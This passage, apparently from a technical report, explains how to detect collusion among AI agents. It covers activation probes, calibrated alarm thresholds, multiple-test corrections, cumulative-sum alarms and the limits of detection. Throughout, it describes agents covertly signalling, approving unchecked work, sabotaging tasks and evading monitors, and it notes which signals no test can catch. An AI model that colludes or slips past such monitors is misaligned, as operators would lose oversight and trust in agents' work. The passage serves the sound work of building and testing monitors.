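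In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the inferior option 96% of the time, and the honest copy never did. The probe that mostly detects instructions separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, although there was no instruction to detect. The free-choice probe reached 0.93. A classifier that counted words in the public messages reached only 0.81, so the probes were detecting more than the agents' vocabulary.

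To check whether the probes were only detecting the colluders' arguments for their option, Mohsin and Rahman also tested only messages written before any colluder had argued for it in public. The AUROCs were still 0.99 and 0.89. When they also required that no colluder had yet argued for it in private, only 133 of these messages were left. The instruction probe scored 0.97 on them, but the free-choice probe scored 0.67, with an uncertainty range that reached 0.50.

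These results are encouraging, but the probes may have responded partly to style. Training may have left traces of the colluders' style in the collusive copy as well as a goal, and the honest copy learned from replies with a different style. Mohsin and Rahman also mention an earlier study by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes trained on generic examples did little better than chance at detecting trained-in behaviour. The instruction probe would also have made a poor alarm as it stood, because it flagged every run with the collusive copy but also 21% of those with the honest copy. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

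### Collusion without an instruction

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents that nobody had told or trained to collude. In an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, two agents review each other's work, but a bug keeps their messages too short for either to check the other's work properly. Some approve it anyway. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent's written explanation mentioned coordination in only two of these.

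Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 in this test, and three of the five methods did no better than chance. It is unclear what the methods should have found, because an agent that approves work it can't check may be doing its partner a favour or may just be careless. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell which.

Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance (0.50) on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. A word-counting classifier reached 0.89 on the same episodes because the agents discussed their collusion openly. An investigator should therefore read the messages before setting up a probe.

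### Who can use a probe

Probes need the activations of every agent, and Rose and colleagues list several parties that can record them. A company can probe agents it runs on openly available models, evaluators can probe a model before its release, and a provider of closed models can probe them on its own servers. OpenAI could have probed the agents on its package server, but the researchers who found the German wiki could not have probed the agents there.

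Detecting collusion from activations is hardest in a marketplace, where competing suppliers may rent closed models from different providers and no provider has the activations of all the agents. Each model also needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one model generally doesn't work on another. The providers would have to score their own customers' agents and put the scores on a common scale before sharing them with the marketplace.

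Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Mohsin and Rahman ran all their experiments on two ordinary graphics cards in about 600 hours of processing. An investigator who has everything needed to replay a run can also recompute the activations later. Examples are harder to get. A probe needs some from colluding agents and many from innocent agents that do similar work, including agents that coordinate honestly.

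Current methods may also fail with large groups of agents. When Rose and colleagues increased the number of agents from four to eight and kept the number of colluders at two, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64. OpenAI's message board had about 1,200 agents.

An operator who can read the agents' prompts can find an instruction to collude without a probe. Probes are more useful when the operator can't see where a goal came from, for example because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page or somebody tampered with the training data. But even a correct alarm identifies only suspicious agents, not the channel they use or the message that carried the signal.

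### A checklist for collusion detectors

Most of Mohsin and Rahman's controls also apply to detectors that use text, bids or timing. Before trusting such a detector, an investigator could check whether its designers did the following:

1. Score it before the outcome is known, on failed attempts as well as successful ones.
2. Include innocent agents that had the same instruction and refused it, and others that coordinated honestly.
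3. Delete the instruction, score the same messages again and see how much of the result remains.
4. Compare agents that had the same prompt but made different choices.
5. Try a baseline that ignores content. Using only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size, Mohsin and Rahman could separate colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88. Against refusers it was 0.54.
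6. Estimate how well anybody could do from the public record. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. A classifier that knew which option every member had argued for in each round caught only 5% of all attempts, so a probe that beats text monitors may just have access to more evidence.
7. Test agents whose goal comes from training and appears in no prompt.
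8. Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with enough innocent cases to measure them. Mohsin and Rahman's 1,900 innocent episodes allow 19 false alarms at 1% but fewer than two at 0.1%, so they generated another 1,994.
9. Repeat the test with new wordings and new tasks, and check that the false-alarm rate stays the same.

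## Setting alarm thresholds and knowing what cannot be detected

When nearly all pairs of agents are innocent, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms, so the detector score needed to justify an investigation depends on how many innocent pairs there are.

### One real alarm in 600

Suppose an operator tests every pair among 1,000 agents, which makes 499,500 pairs. If ten pairs are colluding and recall is 80%, the detector finds eight of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1% it also flags about 5,000 innocent pairs, so only about one alarm in 600 is real. In general,

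share of alarms that are real = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate],

where π is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real. Here π is 0.00002.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arrived at the same base rate for a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect recall, the false-alarm rate had to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowered that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowered it to 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

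Most tests of detectors hide this problem because they contain far too many attacks or failures. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), nearly all of a detector's alarms were correct when 87% of the runs were failures, but only 6% would be correct if failures made up 1% of runs.

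### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 499,500 pairs below 5%, the operator flags only pairs with a p-value below 0.05 / 499,500, or about one in ten million. A permutation test needs about ten million shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that low.

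An operator who can tolerate a few false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *GridAnchor* (2026) applies it to claims that AI agents make about an energy system. The operator sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q × i / m,

and flags the i cases with the lowest p-values. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms.

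Suppose q is 10% and five pairs have p-values of 0.005, 0.03, 0.07, 0.075 and 0.6. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the operator flags the first four pairs, including the one at 0.07, which is above its own limit. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the pair at 0.005.

The procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and two pairs that share an agent are not independent. A version that covers all kinds makes the limits about 14 times stricter for 499,500 pairs.

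Testing fewer pairs is usually better. Suppose the logs contain only 2,000 pairs in which one agent ever read something the other had written. A 1% false-alarm rate then gives about 20 false alarms. If those 2,000 pairs include all ten colluding pairs, 8 of the 28 alarms are real.

Picking the 2,000 pairs whose actions match best and then testing those matches on the same log would produce alarms even if every agent were independent. The operator can avoid this by choosing pairs from one week's log and testing them on the next week's. Narrowing the set of pairs also drops any pair that uses a channel nobody listed. In the matrix for AI agents, for example, the shared rate limit connected every agent to every other.

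### A threshold from innocent episodes

Split-conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The operator runs the detector on m innocent episodes that played no part in its training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up,

where α is the false-alarm rate the operator wants. The detector flags a new episode only if it scores higher than this.

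The method works because a new innocent episode is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 99 innocent episodes and an α of 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest score. A new innocent episode is the hundredth, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. With only 98 episodes, that chance would be 1 in 99, which is more than 1%. A 1% threshold therefore needs at least 99 innocent episodes, and a 0.1% threshold needs at least 999.

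Without the added one in the formula, the threshold for 100 scores would be the plain 99th percentile, which is the second highest score. A new innocent episode will score above that about 2% of the time, rather than 1%. Ghanem's description of the method omits the added one.

Even with the correction, the 1% is an average over all the sets of episodes that the operator might have collected. With 99 episodes, the true false-alarm rate will be above 1% for 37% of such sets, and above 3% for about 5% of them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that gives 95% confidence in the threshold. It requires at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent innocent cases, about three times as many:

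| False-alarm rate | Episodes needed on average | Episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

*GridAnchor* corrects for many tests using a p-value from the same ranking, calculated as in a permutation test but with innocent episodes in place of shuffles. With 999 innocent episodes, this p-value can't fall below 0.001. To flag ten of 499,500 pairs at a q of 10%, the operator would need p-values of about two in a million, which would require about half a million innocent pairs for calibration. If the operator first narrowed the search to 2,000 pairs, 1,999 innocent pairs would be enough.

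An alarm threshold will be too low if it is set using innocent episodes that the detector saw in training. In *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 9.1% when set on training episodes and 5.3% when set on separate ones.

The operator also has to decide whether the false-alarm rate applies to each message or to a whole episode. If a detector checks ten messages at 5% each and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of innocent episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a rate of 5% per call led to flags in 59% of episodes. Calibrating on the highest score in each innocent episode controls the per-episode rate but lowers recall. With its per-episode threshold, the paper's detector caught only 26% of the episodes in which an agent leaked something.

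Calibrating a monitor for a given false-alarm rate does not guarantee any level of recall. *PrefixGuard* (2026) calibrated 48 versions of a monitor for a 10% false-alarm rate, and 25 of them never raised an alarm. These monitors sorted runs into a few levels of risk, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that flagging it would have exceeded the 10% limit. One of Gao's detectors had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 real cases at its 5% threshold.

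### When innocent agents change

The ranking argument fails if new innocent episodes differ from the ones used for calibration. Mohsin and Rahman worded each private instruction in their benchmark five ways and always tested their probe on a wording left out of training. Honest agents with private instructions scored higher on the new wordings than expected, so the usual threshold did not hold false alarms to the intended rate.

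Setting the threshold on a wording held back from the probe's training restored the false-alarm guarantee, because scores on that wording shifted in the same way. The actual false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%. Recall was 86%. When the probe was moved between tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other, although the probe still ranked the agents well. An operator can fix this by recalibrating on honest episodes from the new task, without any examples of collusion.

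Gao found a larger shift in tests of attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao had enough calibration cases, and calculated that one of these results would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

Scores can also shift downwards. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal activity, recall at the old threshold fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told colluders to evade the monitor. False alarms also almost disappeared, because nearly all agents' scores had dropped. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. An operator should therefore investigate a sudden fall in false alarms as well as a rise.

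In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) found that a fixed baseline kept flagging agents that were only learning from their environment, while a continually adapting one could miss a sufficiently slow change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) adds that the false-alarm rate can stay exactly on target while such a change goes undetected. A sensible compromise is to use an adaptive threshold for daily alarms and regularly compare the agents with a fixed sample from before deployment.

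### The cumulative-sum alarm

Evidence about a pair of agents often arrives one round at a time. Repeating an ordinary test after every round would multiply the false alarms, just as checking ten messages does. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score instead. In the form given in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the score after each round is

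S = max(0, previous S + Z),

where Z is the natural logarithm of how probable the latest observation is if the agents are signalling, divided by how probable it is if they are not. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose two innocent agents agree in 75% of rounds because of a public cue, and signalling would raise this to 90%. An agreement adds ln(0.90 / 0.75), or 0.18, to the score. A disagreement adds ln(0.10 / 0.25), or −0.92, which cancels about five agreements. While the agents are innocent, the score falls on average and keeps returning to zero. If they start signalling, it rises by about 0.07 per round on average. Without the floor at zero, a year of innocent behaviour would push the score so low that the alarm would take a very long time to sound once signalling began.

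Setting h to the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2, ensures an average of at least 10,000 rounds between false alarms. The average delay before a real alarm is then about 9.2 / 0.073, or 127 rounds. According to *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025), no other method with the same average time between false alarms can have a substantially shorter average delay when that time is long.

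With 499,500 pairs, an average of 10,000 rounds between false alarms for each pair could still mean 50 false alarms per round. To get one false alarm per 1,000 rounds across all the pairs, the operator would need an h of about 20. This makes false alarms 50,000 times rarer but only doubles the delay, to about 280 rounds. An operator who would have to shut agents down after an alarm might prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm within a fixed period, which is one of the other criteria in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026).

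The weakness of this method is that the operator has to guess what signalling would look like. If signalling raised agreement only to 80%, the score in the example would still fall by 0.037 per round on average, and the alarm might not sound for a very long time. The operator can run several sums with different guesses, or learn Z from examples, though examples of covert signals are scarce. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a language model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay there was about 1.3 tokens. A detector that assumed the wrong distribution took 41 tokens, and a learned one took 11 to 13 on the cases it caught.

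### Why weak signals need long records

The number of rounds a test needs depends on how far signalling shifts the agents' behaviour. The usual measure is the divergence

D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)],

where p(x) is the probability of action x when agents are innocent and q(x) is its probability when they are signalling. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If signalling raises agreement from 75% to about 81%, D is about 0.01 nats per round.

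Stein's lemma, which *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) proves, states that at a fixed false-alarm rate, the best possible test's chance of missing a signal shrinks roughly as e^(−nD) over n independent rounds. For a 1% chance of a miss,

n = ln(100) / D = 4.6 / 0.01 ≈ 460 rounds.

This is optimistic, because the lemma applies to very long records and leaves out the extra rounds that a strict threshold requires. By the usual normal approximation, we would need about 800 rounds at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 1,100 at 1%, and 2,800 at the one in ten million that Bonferroni's correction requires for 499,500 pairs. Halving the shift in behaviour roughly quadruples these numbers.

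Whether 460 rounds is a lot depends on how often the agents act. Two agents that act once a minute complete them in under eight hours, but two suppliers that bid once a week would take almost nine years.

Ghanem gives a limit that applies to any test of the observed behaviour, however clever:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D / 2),

where D is now the divergence over the whole record. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a single round at 0.01 nats, recall can't exceed 8%. After 100 independent rounds D is 1 and the limit is 72%, and after 200 rounds the formula no longer limits recall at all. If the monitor sees only a random quarter of the messages, D is at most a quarter as large, so the same evidence takes at least four times as many rounds.

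Some codes cannot be detected from the messages alone, however long the record. An operator who finds nothing should therefore report how large a shift the test could have detected, rather than conclude that the agents are not signalling. For example, 1,100 rounds can support the claim that no signal raises agreement above 81%.

### Ghanem's combined detector

No single test covers every channel, so Ghanem proposed in August 2026 to combine five kinds of evidence: the mutual information between agents' outputs and the outcome over repeated runs, a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities, unusual wording, the timing of actions, and patterns in tool calls. A classifier turns them into one score, and the alarm threshold is set using innocent episodes. This is better than raising an alarm whenever any one of five tests is positive, because five independent tests, each with a 1%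 false-alarm rate, would together raise false alarms in 4.9% of innocent episodes.

The detector is meant for a marketplace whose operator can't see inside the suppliers' models. Ghanem plans to test it on simulated procurement, peer review and code review, against agents that change their signalling code in response to the detector. That would be a much better test than one with a fixed signalling code. Ghanem also suggests linking each agent's records across sessions, so that weak evidence can accumulate in something like a cumulative sum.

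None of this shows that the detector works. Ghanem labels all the numbers in the paper's result tables "illustrative placeholders" and has not measured any of them, so they are not evidence. The limit on recall is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on them.

The proposed classifier also needs labelled examples of collusion to learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and it may give too little weight to a channel that rarely appears in them. An operator without such examples might do better to run a few well-understood tests separately and correct for the number of tests.

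### After an alarm

An operator should first check each alarm with a second, independent test. If that test also has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, running it on the 5,000 alarms from all 499,500 pairs would leave about six real alarms and 50 false ones. Running it on the 28 alarms from the narrowed list of 2,000 pairs would also leave about six real ones, but usually no false ones.

These figures hold only if the two tests make different mistakes. Mutual information and a permutation test on the same log will both give a false alarm if the agents read the same unrecorded news feed, so a replay with altered messages is a better second test. It is also feasible with 28 pairs, requiring about 50,000 replies for each direction tested.

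People should then examine the alarms that remain, but their judgement is fallible too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), reviewers of AI agents' work judged sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments, but also in 17 of 49 honest ones. At these rates, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the assignments flagged this way would be sabotaged. Reviewers who know which two agents and which messages to look at have an easier task, but they should still look for specific evidence, such as a private note that explains a code, rather than rely on an overall impression.

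The threshold should also depend on how many alarms the staff can handle, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends. If a team can properly investigate ten pairs a week, a threshold that produces 200 alarms a week will mostly waste its time.

The reviewers should keep a record of every innocent explanation they checked, what data they used and what they found. For two agents that seem to signal through prices, the record might look like this:

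| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Same model or shared identifier | Run isolated copies on the same prompts |
| Same news or public prices | Compare the agents within rounds that had the same cue |
| Shared queue or outage | Compare request times with release times |
| Open message | Read everything either agent could see |
| Permitted cooperation | Check the rules and the agents' instructions |

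An entry can also read "could not check", for example because the developer has withdrawn the model. A later reviewer can then see how much of the case depends on explanations that nobody could rule out.

During the review, the operator can limit the damage by closing the suspected channel or pausing the agents. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also lists recalibration and switching to a fallback as possible responses to an alarm. If a harmless model update caused the alarm, the old threshold no longer applies, and the operator should set a new one using a random sample of new innocent episodes. Using only the false alarms that reviewers have cleared would push the threshold far too high, because those are the innocent episodes with the highest scores.
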